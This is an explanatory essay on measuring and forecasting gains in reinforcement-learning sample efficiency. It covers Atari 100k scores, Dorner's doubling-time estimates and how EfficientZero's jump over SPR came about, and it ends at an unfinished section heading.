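# Forecasting trends and jumps in reinforcement learning sample efficiency

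## What sample efficiency is and what counts as a jump

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a number that rewards or penalizes the outcome, and adjusts itself to collect more reward later. Sample efficiency measures how little trial and error the agent needs to learn. DQN, the 2015 agent that first reached human level on a large share of Atari video games, played each game for the equivalent of about 39 days, while some later agents get similar results from two hours of play.

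Much of that gain built up gradually over years of papers, but some came in single large steps. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu et al., 2021) presented an agent called EfficientZero, whose median score after two hours of play was above the human score and more than double the previous best. The result led Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about AI risk, to argue over whether such a jump fits the view that AI progress is smooth. A forecaster wants to know how large the next gain will be, when it will come, and which facts, such as a long lull or an influx of new researchers, should change the forecast.

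### Learning Pong from scratch

Pong is a video game version of table tennis. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that researchers use. The agent moves the right-hand paddle and the computer moves the left-hand one. The agent gains a point when the computer misses the ball and loses a point when the agent misses. The first side to 21 wins, so the agent's final score lies between −21 and 21. The agent has six actions: up, down or stay, each with or without the fire button that starts play.

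The agent receives a stream of pictures called frames, each 210 by 160 pixels, and the console draws sixty of them a second. Most agents repeat each chosen action for a few frames, commonly four, as *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains. A step is one choice of action, so on Atari one step usually covers four frames. The reward is the change in the game score since the last step, and an episode is one playthrough from start to finish.

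Some papers state training budgets in steps and others in frames, and a reader who confuses the two can be wrong by a factor of four. Machado and colleagues recommend counting every frame, including skipped ones. They advise against counting episodes because a better player survives longer in many games, so an agent that improves early would train on more frames than other agents given the same number of episodes.

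Training from scratch means the agent starts with no knowledge of the game. A neural network picks the actions, and its weights begin as random numbers, so the agent moves the paddle erratically and loses almost every point. The learning algorithm then gradually adjusts the weights to favor actions that led to reward. Algorithms differ greatly in how fast they learn. Lu and colleagues trained several recent agents on 100,000 steps of Pong, with one training run each. At the end, DreamerV3 still lost by an average of 5.5 points, while Simulus won by an average of 20.8.

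### Putting different games on one scale

Eighteen points in Pong and 800 points in Alien do not average to anything meaningful. Researchers therefore rescale the score of each game:

human-normalized score = (agent score − random score) / (human score − random score)

The normalized score is 0 for random play and 1, or 100%, for the human reference player. *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives raw scores for an agent called SPR. In Boxing, random play scores 0.1, the human 12.1 and SPR 35.8, so SPR's normalized score is 35.7 / 12.0, or 2.98, about three times the human level. In Alien, the same three raw scores are 227.8, 7,127.7 and 801.5, and SPR's normalized score is 0.08. Part of this difference comes from the scale. Only 12 points separate the human from random play in Boxing, so each extra point there adds 0.08 to the normalized score,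 as much as SPR's entire gain over random play in Alien.

An outlier like Boxing can distort the mean. SPR's normalized scores in Boxing, Assault, Amidar and Alien are 2.98, 0.67, 0.10 and 0.08. Their mean is 0.96, close to the human level of 1, even though SPR falls well short of the human in three of the four games. The median is 0.39.

The median has its own defects, which Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) describe in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. An agent could score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median. The median is also noisy, because two training runs of the same algorithm can produce quite different scores. They estimated that a dependable median requires 50 to 100 runs per game, but most papers had used three or five. For SPR, the expected median differed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100, while SPR's lead over the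 agent they compared it with was 0.08.

Agarwal and colleagues prefer to summarize results with the interquartile mean (IQM), which pools the scores from every run on every game and averages the middle half. With 26 games and five runs each, that is 65 of the 130 scores. The IQM resists outliers and requires far fewer runs than the median to detect a given improvement. But it doesn't correct for differences in how papers measure performance. Some papers report the best score an agent reached at any time during training, while others report its score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an older agent, DER, by the more generous method used in the paper on a newer agent, CURL, DER scored far higher than CURL's published results. Anyone who takes record scores from published tables therefore risks mistaking a change in scoring method for progress.

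### The Atari 100k benchmark

Most of the evidence on sample efficiency in Atari games since 2019 comes from one test. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh et al., 2019) gave its agent, SimPLe, 102,400 steps per game, which is 409,600 frames or 114 minutes of play. Later papers round this to 100,000 steps and 400,000 frames. *Uncovering RL Integration in SSL Loss* (2024) gives the conventional allowance as 50 million steps, about 500 times as many.

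*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) reports that the professional game tester who set the human scores had also practised for roughly two hours. A normalized score of 1 on Atari 100k therefore means matching a person who has practised the game for about as long. However, the explanatory essay *EfficientZero* points out that the person already has years of experience of the real world and of other video games, while the agent starts with random numbers.

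The 100,000-step limit applies only to real play. SimPLe learned to predict the next frame of the game and then practised on its own predictions for 15.2 million steps, which don't count toward the limit. The rules also don't cap the computation an agent may use on each step.

Kaiser and colleagues chose the benchmark's 26 games by keeping those on which either SimPLe or Rainbow, a strong descendant of DQN, did better than random play within 100,000 steps. This excluded Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must get through a long stretch of the game before the first reward. Some of the remaining games still have features that make exploration difficult. Lu and colleagues call Private Eye exploration-heavy, and in Freeway the agent must walk through all the traffic before it earns anything. DreamerV3 scores 0 in Freeway in the comparison in *NASDAQ* (2026). Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026)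 therefore overstate slightly when they describe the 26 games, in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, as requiring no advanced exploration or memory. Still, the selection leans toward games on which fast learning had already begun in 2019, and a trend measured on them may not carry over to games where it had not.

### Higher scores, fewer samples, less computation

"Progress" in this field can mean a higher final score, the same score from fewer samples, or the same score from less computation. An algorithm can gain on one of these and lose on another. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) compares two agents, Agent57 and the newer MEME, at several points in training. These are their average scores in Alien:

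| Agent | Frames of training | Score in Alien |
|---|---|---|
| MEME | 200 million | 41,049 |
| MEME | 1 billion | 83,683 |
| Agent57 | 1 billion | 3,094 |
| Agent57 | 90 billion | 252,890 |

By final score Agent57 is three times better. By what it does with a billion frames it is hopeless next to MEME.

Sample efficiency can also improve without computational efficiency, and vice versa. Schwarzer and colleagues' agent, BBF, plays Atari 100k about as well as EfficientZero after the same 100,000 steps but takes at most a quarter of the running time, so it greatly improved computational efficiency and hardly improved sample efficiency. Feigenbaum and colleagues trained five copies of BBF together and averaged their estimates, which raised the IQM from 0.84 to 0.96 on the same number of steps but multiplied the computing time by about eight.

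Researchers often deliberately use more computation to reduce the number of samples an agent needs. They do this by raising the replay ratio, which is the number of learning updates the agent makes per step of play. The agent stores its past experience and can learn from it repeatedly. DQN made one update for every four steps, a ratio of 0.25, whereas BBF in its main version makes eight updates per step. Researchers accept the extra computation because samples are hard to collect on a robot or in a hospital, though they are easy to collect in a video game.

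Sample efficiency in the strict sense is measured at a fixed score. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, defines it as 1/S, where S is the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach a given score on a given task. He prefers this to comparing scores at a fixed number of samples because it is unclear whether twice the score is twice as good, whereas needing twice as many samples means half the efficiency.

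No general rule converts a difference in score into a difference in samples, because the effect of extra data varies by game. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) reports scores for OTRainbow, a retuned Rainbow, at 100,000 and 500,000 steps. With five times the data, its normalized score rose from 19% to 112% in Kangaroo and from 73% to 136% in Pong, but only from 9.6% to 9.7% in Alien, and it fell slightly in Gopher.

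Atari 100k fixes the number of samples and reports the score, which makes it awkward to use for forecasting sample efficiency. A new record is good evidence that sample efficiency rose, but the old and new scores alone are not enough to calculate by what factor. EfficientZero's median score was more than double the previous best, but its sample efficiency may have risen by a different factor.

### From a gain to a jump

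The gain factor is S_old / S_new, where S_old is the number of samples the previous best method needs to reach a given score and S_new is the number the new method needs. Measuring it precisely requires a training curve, which plots score against samples, because scores at a few points in training give only bounds. For example, MEME scored 41,049 points in Alien after 200 million frames. Agent57 scored far less than that after one billion frames and far more after 90 billion, so if its score rose steadily, the gain factor at that level is between 5 and 450.

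Whether a result counts as a jump also depends on which agents "previous best" covers. Schwarzer and colleagues report that BBF reaches human level with a fifth of the samples that SR-SPR needs, and at most a sixteenth of what DQN or Rainbow needs. These are all model-free agents, which do not plan with a learned model of the game. EfficientZero, which does, had reached human level two years earlier. Compared with the best published result of any kind at the time, BBF's gain factor was close to 1.

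Most papers do not move the state of the art. The agent in *NASDAQ*, for example, has a mean score of 0.93, below the 1.25 listed in the same table for the older DreamerV3. SPR did move it in 2020, when it raised the median score on Atari 100k to 0.415, as *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020) reports. A trend is a curve fitted to the state of the art over time. Dorner found that an exponential fits well for sample efficiency, which means that the best sample efficiency has a constant doubling time. Over each doubling time, the number of samples needed to reach a fixed score halves. Dorner's estimates of the doubling time for Atari range from 10 to 18 months, depending on the score he held fixed.

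With a doubling time in hand, a forecaster can convert any gain factor into time:

time = doubling time × log₂(gain factor)

A 4x gain in sample efficiency is two doublings, which equals 24 months of progress if the doubling time is 12 months. This conversion is only as accurate as the estimated doubling time. The same gain equals 20 months of progress if the doubling time is 10 months, and 36 months if it is 18.

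For forecasting purposes, a jump is a gain in sample efficiency from a single publication that is clearly larger than the trend predicted for the time since the last record. Whether a 4x gain counts therefore depends on how old the last record is. Suppose sample efficiency doubles every 12 months. If the last record is six months old, the trend predicts a gain of about 1.4x. A 4x gain equals 24 months of progress at the trend rate, so it puts the field 18 months ahead of the trend and counts as a jump. If the last record is two years old, the trend already predicts 4x, so the same gain is not a jump.

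## Fitting a trend to published results

Converting a gain factor into months of progress requires a doubling time, and the most systematic source for one is still Florian Dorner's February 2021 study. Dorner collected learning curves from other researchers' papers published up to August 2020 and calculated how fast the number of samples needed to reach a given score had fallen. The same method works on any benchmark with published learning curves.

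### From learning curves to a doubling time

Fitting a trend starts with choosing a task and a score level. For Atari, Dorner used the median human-normalized score over 57 games, and one of his levels was DQN's score. A good level is one that many algorithms reach, but not immediately. A very high level leaves few points to fit because few algorithms reach it. Modern algorithms pass a very low level so early that nobody can read the crossing off the plot. Dorner lost three results this way on HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged animal learns to run.

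For each algorithm, he noted the number of samples at which the learning curve first reached the level. He dated the result by the first version of the paper that contained it, usually a preprint. Once the results are in order of date, the lowest number of samples so far is the record. The last step is to fit an exponential to the record:

log₂(samples needed) = a − t / d

Here t is the time in months, a is a constant and d is the doubling time of sample efficiency. The number of samples halves every d months, so on a base-2 logarithmic scale the exponential is a straight line that falls by one unit in that time.

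Dorner fixed a score and measured how many samples agents needed to reach it, so that results would be comparable across tasks. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had made the same choice in 2020 for image recognition, where they found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 system, halved every 16 months. The method doesn't count an agent's success on a task that no agent could solve before, because there is no earlier number of samples to compare it with. Dorner concedes that such successes could be seen as most of the field's progress.

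### What Dorner found

Thirteen Atari algorithms had usable curves. The doubling time for sample efficiency was 11 months at DQN's score. At the scores of three later agents, it was 10 months for Double DQN, 15 for Dueling DQN and 18 for C51.

He also studied continuous control, in which the agent sets the forces at the joints of a simulated body instead of pressing buttons. In state-based tasks the agent receives the simulator's numbers for the body, such as joint positions, while in pixel-based tasks it learns from images. Doubling times ranged from 5 to 24 months on state-based tasks, with an average of 11, and from 4 to 9 months on pixel-based tasks, with an average of 5.

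The doubling time can depend as much on the chosen performance level as on the task. On Hopper, where a one-legged body learns to move forward, it was 24 months at a score of 1,000 and 8 months at 3,000. The pixel-based figures are less reliable than the others because their benchmark, the DeepMind Control Suite, dated only from 2018, and many of the agents tested on it were designed specifically to use fewer samples.

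Almost all the improvements came from off-policy algorithms, which can learn from the same stored experience many times. Learned models of the environment also helped, mainly in continuous control. On pixel-based tasks, many of the best agents had an extra training objective, such as reconstructing the image, so they learned to interpret images before they had learned much from rewards.

Over the same years, researchers trained their agents on far more samples. The largest Atari runs grew 450-fold, from DQN's 200 million frames per game in 2015 to 90 billion, doubling every 7 months. In playing time, they grew from 39 days to more than 47 years. Fast simulators running in parallel made this practical. DQN's training took 9.5 days, whereas MuZero, a 2019 agent that plans with a learned model, processed 20 billion frames in 12 hours.

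Agents trained on more samples scored higher, so Dorner compared two trends to estimate how much this contributed to progress. Among agents trained on exactly 200 million frames, the record median score doubled every 23 months. With no limit on frames, it doubled every 12 months. He concludes that roughly half of the progress in scores came from using more samples, and the rest from better algorithms and more computation. Both trends rest on a handful of records, so the split is approximate. Still, a forecaster who looks only at high scores will credit algorithms with gains that came from longer training.

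### Three ways to treat the record

Most papers don't set a record, and the estimated doubling time depends on what the forecaster does with them. Dorner tried three rules:

- **Every publication.** At the date of each paper, plot the record as it stood, whether or not the paper changed it. This was his main method. A lull during which papers keep appearing adds a row of points at the same height, which flattens the line.
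- **Jumps only.** Plot only the papers that set a record. A lull between two records still counts, because it separates them in time, but a lull after the latest record has no effect at all.
- **Continuous.** Treat the record as a step function that has a value at every moment, and fit the exponential to that. A lull counts according to its length, however many papers appeared during it. The forecaster has to choose an end date, however, and isolated early results have a strong influence.

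An invented series shows how much this matters. Suppose five papers report the frames their agents need to reach some fixed score:

| Paper | Month | Frames needed | Record so far | log₂ of record (in millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 64 million | 64 million | 6 |
| B | 12 | 16 million | 16 million | 4 |
| C | 24 | 8 million | 8 million | 3 |
| D | 36 | 20 million | 8 million | 3 |
| E | 48 | 12 million | 8 million | 3 |

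Under the jumps-only rule, the fit uses A, B and C. An ordinary least-squares line through the last column falls by 0.125 per month, so the doubling time is 1 / 0.125, or 8 months. If every publication counts, D and E each add a point at 3. The line then falls by only 0.058 per month, which gives a doubling time of 17 months. A 4x gain therefore corresponds to 16 months of progress under the jumps-only rule and 34 months when every publication counts, although the history is the same.

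Under the every-publication rule, the estimate can change with the timing of papers that set no record. If D and E had both appeared in month 26, the estimate would be 9 months, even though neither paper improved on earlier results. The continuous rule avoids this but is sensitive to the end date. It gives 13 months if the series stops at month 48, and 24 months if it runs for two more years without a record.

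Dorner's Atari estimates, in months, show the same pattern:

| Score level | Every publication | Jumps only | Continuous, to November 2019 | Continuous, to August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 10.8 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 12.2 |
| Double DQN | 9.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Dueling DQN | 15.4 | 14.0 | 13.8 | 17.0 |
| C51 | 17.8 | 1.2 | 25.6 | 42.6 |

The choice of rule makes a modest difference for the first three levels. For C51, the estimates range from 1.2 to 42.6 months, which is too wide to be useful. The record at that level changed only once in three years, so the jumps-only line passes through two points, and the other rules give different weights to the period after them, when no new record was set. Dorner suspects that a noisy outlier may be the cause. A single curve that looks too good can hold the record for years.

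For forecasting, the jumps-only rule is the hardest to defend, since it ignores a stall that may still be going on. The continuous rule isn't always the cautious choice. On most of the pixel-based tasks, it gave the shortest doubling times because it put a lot of weight on gains over D4PG, a weak early agent. It seems best to compute the doubling time under all three rules, and to distrust the trend if the results differ by more than a few months.

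### Faults in the data

Published learning curves give only a rough measure of sample efficiency. Scores fluctuate during training, so a curve may briefly reach the target score before the agent can achieve it reliably. Some plots were too coarse to read, so Dorner had to interpolate. The Atari curves also rarely reached the final scores the same papers reported. This shortfall was second largest for DQN, the earliest algorithm, which may make later progress look bigger than it was.

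Papers sometimes report very different results for the same algorithm. PlaNet was an early agent that learned a model of its environment from images. In the original PlaNet paper, even the 5% quantile of runs reaches about 600 points on a running task, Cheetah Run, after roughly 1,000 episodes (1 million steps). In the later paper on its successor, Dreamer, PlaNet's average stays below 524 points through 5 million steps. Dorner used a third paper's curve for PlaNet, but these two curves would give very different records.

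A more serious problem is that the early researchers weren't trying to save samples. They wanted high final scores and could generate simulated frames very easily, so they had little reason to tune their agents for fast learning. Retuning alone later made the Rainbow agent more than ten times as sample-efficient when it was trained on few frames. If researchers paid more attention to sample efficiency over time, part of the measured trend reflects a change in their goals.

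Dorner replies that if this effect were large, he would expect the early algorithms to have used many more samples than his trendlines predict, and they didn't. This check would catch a sudden change in priorities but could miss a gradual one, which would make the whole line steeper. Rerunning the old algorithms with settings tuned for few samples would be a better test. Dorner recommends this, but notes that it would take a lot of work.

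His counts also cover only the final training run. Researchers use many more samples while they develop an agent and choose its settings. For example, OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, was first trained while its developers kept changing the network, and retraining the finished design took less than a third as long. These extra samples matter most for robots and other systems whose settings can't be worked out in simulation first.

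### Where the exponential has to break

On Walker Walk, a pixel-based task in which a simulated body learns to walk, the doubling time for sample efficiency at a score of 400 was 4.5 months. Dorner calculates that at this rate an agent would need only one sample within six and a half years, or by early 2027 counting from the end of his data. An agent almost certainly can't learn to walk from one sample, so the trend has to break before then.

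The trend becomes implausible long before it reaches one sample. An episode on this benchmark lasts 1,000 steps, which is about ten doublings above one step. Ten doublings take 45 months at this rate, so the trend implies that an agent will learn to walk within its first episode by about 2023. A forecaster can check any trend this way by computing when the predicted number of samples falls to one episode. If that date is close, the doubling time is a poor guide to the next few years. Harder tasks, which still need millions of samples, leave more room for the trend to continue.

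Progress could also change pace long before it reaches such a floor. Dorner expects it to slow down if much of the past gain came from tuning, since tuning has diminishing returns and good settings often don't carry over to new problems. He thinks it could speed up if reinforcement learning found commercial uses in the physical world, where samples cost money.

### Small budgets reorder the algorithms

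Dorner's Atari levels come from agents trained on 200 million frames, so his doubling times may not apply to Atari 100k, which allows only 400,000 frames (100,000 steps). Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, trained DQN and six algorithms derived from it at both budgets and found that the ranking at 200 million frames did not hold at 400,000.

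Three of the agents, C51, QRDQN and IQN, learn a distribution of possible future rewards for each action, while simpler agents learn only the average. This helps when data is plentiful. At 100,000 steps, however, the simpler Dueling DQN of 2016 had a median normalized score of 0.23, compared with 0.09 for C51, 0.08 for QRDQN and 0.05 for IQN. Its lead over C51 doesn't hold for the mean score, where C51 was slightly ahead at 0.31 to 0.29.

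Korkmaz also proves, for a simplified class of learning problems, that such reversals can happen. A small model that fits the environment less accurately can do better while data is scarce, because it has less to learn. A larger, more accurate model then overtakes it as data accumulates. When learning curves cross like this, the record holder depends on the score level. One example in Dorner's data is LASER, an agent that scored well at 200 million frames but didn't improve on the record at lower scores because its learning curve was unusually straight.

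This makes it harder to mark the best result so far, because the best algorithm for a small budget may be an old one that nobody has tried there. DrQ, an agent that trains on randomly altered copies of each image, appeared to beat the small-budget version of Rainbow by 82%. But its designers had built it on Dueling DQN and hadn't compared it with Dueling DQN alone. When Korkmaz made that comparison, the published gain shrank to 11%, and a later reimplementation of DrQ scored below Dueling DQN. A record line drawn from the published comparisons would have shown a large improvement where there was little or none.

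### Continuous control since 2020

No later study seems to have repeated Dorner's measurements. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) still relies on them for reinforcement learning. It gives the doubling times as 5 to 18 months, but Dorner's estimates range from about 4 to 24 months.

Agents for continuous control have kept improving. EfficientZero chose its moves by searching through a short list of possible actions, which doesn't work when a joint force can take any value. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) solved this by sampling a limited number of candidate actions and searching among those. Some candidates come from the agent's current policy and others from a flatter distribution, so the search also considers actions the agent would rarely take. With budgets of 50,000 to 200,000 steps, the new agent beat DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 Atari and control tasks.

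But DreamerV3 is a generalist, and specialized agents already outperformed it in each domain. Wang and colleagues report that their agent also beats the previous best by a significant margin on a variety of tasks, but for each domain they describe it as surpassing or closely matching the previous best. The 50 wins over DreamerV3 therefore don't show how much the best results improved. The budgets also suggest that learning to walk within a single episode, which the Walker Walk trend predicted for about 2023, was still some way off.

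Other researchers changed the neural network instead of the planning. *SimBa* (2024) was meant to make larger networks perform better than smaller ones, which they often fail to do in reinforcement learning. It uses shortcuts around layers and rescales the signals inside the network, which biases the network toward simple functions. In tests on simulated humanoids and dogs, which are among the hardest bodies to control, networks with a stronger bias toward simple functions earned more reward.

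Two papers from 2026 allow a comparison across several years of agents: *NASDAQ*, and Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*. Both test agents on 28 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where the maximum score is 1,000. Liu and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps per task. Their own agent, OG-SPR, learns to predict both the next image and its own internal summary of later ones. These are the mean scores:

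| Agent | State-based, *NASDAQ* | Pixel-based, *NASDAQ* | Pixel-based, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | – | 510 | 510 |
| DreamerV3 | 530 | 463 | 536 |
| TD-MPC2 | 783 | 492 | 485 |
| MR.Q | 791 | 598 | 599 |
| NASDAQ | 805 | 606 | – |
| OG-SPR | – | – | 626 |

The newest agents lead, but by small margins. DreamerV3's pixel-based score differs by 73 points between the two papers, which is more than the 27-point gap between MR.Q and OG-SPR. Scores on the state-based tasks are also near the maximum. NASDAQ's median is 927 out of 1,000, so an agent that learned the same tasks in half the steps would barely improve on that score. Fixed-budget scores can therefore make progress look slower than it is, which is a practical reason to use Dorner's method.

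None of these averages gives a doubling time. The humanoid tasks in Liu and colleagues' experiments do allow a rough bound, because they trained agents on those for 2 million steps as well:

| Task | MR.Q, 2 million steps | OG-SPR, 500,000 steps | OG-SPR, 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid run | 27 | 3 | 100 |
| Humanoid stand | 79 | 12 | 339 |
| Humanoid walk | 48 | 15 | 316 |

On all three tasks, OG-SPR needs between 500,000 and 2 million steps to pass the score that MR.Q reached with 2 million. The gain in sample efficiency at that score is therefore between 1x and 4x. MR.Q appeared at a conference in April 2025 and OG-SPR in August 2026, 16 months later. At Dorner's pixel-based doubling times of 4 to 9 months, the expected gain over 16 months is between 3.4x and 16x, so only the slowest of his rates is compatible with these results.

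That is weak evidence that progress on pixel-based control has slowed. MR.Q's average of 79 on the standing task comes from five runs and has a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 200. The humanoid tasks are also much harder than the ones Dorner measured, and MR.Q scores below a tenth of the maximum on all of them. A proper test would use the learning curves of all these agents to find how many steps each one needs to reach a fixed score on Dorner's original tasks.

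## The Atari 100k record from 2019 to 2026

Researchers have used the same games and interaction budget for Atari 100k since 2019, so the scores show when progress came and how uneven it was, though they don't directly give a doubling time.

Some agents search ahead before each move, using a learned model of the game to estimate where different sequences of actions would lead. Others choose a move directly from what is on the screen. Search takes extra computation at every step, so many researchers compare a new agent only with others that don't search, and call the best of those the state of the art.

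Most of the scores below up to EfficientZero come from Ye and colleagues. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the scores for BBF and for data-efficient Rainbow (DER), a version of Rainbow retuned to learn from little data. It also presents its own unnamed agent. DyMoDreamer comes from *DyMoDreamer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), and EASimulus comes from *From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026). MeanQ-BBF is the group of five BBF copies that Feigenbaum and colleagues trained together.

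| Agent | Date | Searches ahead | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | March 2019 | no | 0.443 | 0.144 | – |
| DER | 2019 | no | 0.350 | 0.189 | 0.183 |
| OTRainbow | March 2020 | no | 0.264 | 0.204 | – |
| CURL | April 2020 | no | 0.381 | 0.175 | – |
| DrQ | April 2020 | no | 0.357 | 0.268 | – |
| SPR | July 2020 | no | 0.704 | 0.415 | – |
| EfficientZero | November 2021 | yes | 1.904 | 1.160 | – |
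| BBF | May 2023 | no | 2.247 | 0.917 | 1.045 |
| EfficientZero V2 | March 2024 | yes | close to or above the previous best | – | – |
| DyMoDreamer | September 2025 | no | 1.566 | 0.713 | – |
| EASimulus | January 2026 | no | 1.818 | 0.773 | 1.004 |
| Chen and colleagues' agent | August 2026 | no | 1.799 | 1.045 | 1.070 |
| MeanQ-BBF | 2026 | no | – | – | 0.96 |

Which of these results count as records depends on whether they are compared by median or mean score. DER, OTRainbow, DrQ, SPR and EfficientZero each had a higher median than every earlier method. SimPLe held the record for the mean for 16 months, until SPR beat it. EfficientZero and then BBF set later records for the mean, but BBF never held the record for the median.

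### How SPR learns from its own predictions

SimPLe learned to predict entire frames of the game. In 2019 and 2020, researchers building the next agents dropped that idea and tried to make Rainbow and similar agents more sample-efficient, first by retuning them and then by improving how their networks process images. CURL trains its network to produce similar representations of two altered copies of the same image. DrQ trains on the altered copies without that extra objective.

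SPR also alters its images, but it adds a prediction task:

1. One part of the network, the encoder, turns the latest frames into a list of numbers, the agent's internal state.
2. A second part takes this state and the actions the agent went on to choose, and predicts the agent's internal states over the next few steps.
3. The encoder then processes the frames that really followed, and training adjusts the weights to bring the predicted states closer to the real ones.

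This helps because rewards are scarce. Most steps of Pong bring no reward, so an agent that learns only from rewards learns little from them. But every step is followed by another frame, which SPR can compare with its prediction. SPR only has to predict the features that its own encoder extracts, whereas SimPLe had to predict each pixel.

SPR uses the predictions only for training. When it plays, it picks the action with the highest estimated future reward, as DQN does.

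### How MuZero plans

Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero on MuZero, which does use its predictions to play. MuZero has four networks, which it trains together:

- The representation network turns the latest frames into an internal state.
- The dynamics network takes a state and an action, and predicts the next state and the reward.
- The policy network gives each action a probability, as a first guess at how promising it is.
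- The value network estimates the total future reward from a state, with later rewards counting for less.

Before each move, MuZero uses these networks to build a tree of possible futures, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The current state is the root. In each round, the search starts at the root and works its way down. At every state it follows the action with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)) × c

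Q(s,a) is the search's current estimate of the future reward from taking action a in state s, and P(s,a) is the probability the policy network assigns to that action. N(s,a) counts how often the search has tried the action, N(s) is the total for all actions in that state, and c is a factor that grows slowly with N(s). The first term favors actions with high estimated reward, and the second favors actions to which the policy network assigns high probability but which the search has rarely tried.

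When the search reaches the edge of the tree, the dynamics network adds a new state and the value network estimates its value. The search uses that estimate to update Q for the actions that led there. After a set number of rounds, MuZero chooses its move based on how often the search tried each action at the root.

The search usually chooses better than the policy network would alone, so MuZero trains the policy network to imitate it. It trains the value network toward this target:

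z = u₀ + γu₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹uₖ₋₁ + γᵏvₖ

Here u₀ to uₖ₋₁ are the rewards the agent received over the next k steps, vₖ is the value network's estimate for the state it reached, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards.

MuZero was not sample-efficient, even though it used planning. Ye and colleagues' own implementation of it had a mean score of 0.562 and a median of 0.227 on Atari 100k, well below SPR's scores. They attributed the low scores to three problems that matter most when data is limited, and changed MuZero to address each one.

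### What EfficientZero added

EfficientZero adds a **consistency loss** to MuZero, which trains its dynamics network only through rewards, values and action choices. When the agent moves its paddle up in Pong, for example, the dynamics network predicts the next internal state, and the representation network computes another from the real next frame. Training pulls the first toward the second. A state contains at least a few hundred numbers, so each step gives the model far more to learn from than a single reward could.

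Ye and colleagues tested the effect of the consistency loss by training a decoder to redraw the screen from a trained agent's internal states. The decoder could redraw the current frame whether or not the agent had trained with the loss, but it could redraw predicted future frames only if the agent had.

The EfficientZero paper acknowledges that this loss is quite similar to SPR's. The main difference is that EfficientZero also searches through the predicted states when it chooses a move.

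**Summed rewards.** MuZero predicts the reward at each future step and adds up the predictions. EfficientZero directly predicts the sum of the rewards along a path, called the value prefix, because the search needs only the total and the exact timing of a reward can be hard to predict. In Pong, for example, it is easy to tell from one frame that the ball will pass a motionless paddle within the next twenty steps, but hard to tell exactly when. Ye and colleagues compared the two methods on the same 100,000 steps of Pong. Step-by-step prediction fitted the training data better, but its errors on new data were much larger after five predicted steps.

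**Correction of old data.** With only 100,000 steps, an agent has to reuse old experience, much of which it collected when it played worse. The rewards in the target z then reflect moves it would no longer make. EfficientZero uses fewer recorded rewards the older the data is. Where it stops using them, it runs a fresh search with its current networks and uses the value the search finds:

z = u₀ + γu₁ + … + γˡ⁻¹uₗ₋₁ + γˡνₗ

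The horizon l is at most k and is shorter for older data, and νₗ is the value from the new search. In the game Up N Down, this reduced the average error of the targets from 0.657 to 0.569.

Ye and colleagues then removed one addition at a time. MuZero, which has none of the three, ran with the same settings:

| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 0.562 | 0.227 |
| EfficientZero without consistency loss | 0.881 | 0.340 |
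| EfficientZero without value prefix | 1.482 | 0.552 |
| EfficientZero without correction of old data | 1.475 | 0.836 |
| Full EfficientZero | 1.904 | 1.160 |

The consistency loss matters most. Without it, the median is lower than SPR's. The additions also reinforce each other. Removing them one at a time lowers the mean by 1.02, 0.42 and 0.43, a total of 1.87, but the full agent's mean is only 1.34 higher than MuZero's. One plausible reason is that better search and better targets help more once the model predicts accurately.

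EfficientZero's jump came largely from combining two existing lines of work, MuZero's search and SPR's kind of training. The jump didn't depend on having every addition, because the agent would still have doubled SPR's mean score and beaten its median with the consistency loss and either one of the other additions.

### How broad the jump was

EfficientZero's mean score was 190.4% of the human level and its median was 116.0%, compared with 70.4% and 41.5% for SPR, the previous best. Both figures rose by a factor of 2.7 to 2.8, but SPR still scored higher in seven of the 26 games, including Kangaroo (3,276 to 962).

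Breakout and Demon Attack account for much of the increase in the mean. EfficientZero's normalized scores in these games are 14.1 and 7.2, together 43% of its total over all 26 games. Without them, its mean is 1.18 and SPR's is 0.73, so the ratio of the two means falls from 2.7 to 1.6.

The median of 1.160 is also fragile. It is the average of the scores for the two middle games, Q\*bert at 1.15 and Pong at 1.17, and the next game down is Freeway at 0.74. If either Q\*bert or Pong had scored below Freeway, EfficientZero's median would have been about 0.95, below the human level.

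The average of the middle half of the 26 game scores is a more robust comparison. It is like the IQM but uses one average score per game instead of every individual run. This average is about 0.44 for SPR and 1.05 for EfficientZero, 2.4 times as high. EfficientZero beat the human score in 14 games, and SPR did so in seven. The jump was large by almost any measure, but the mean exaggerates how widely the gains were spread across games.

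### BBF reaches similar scores without search

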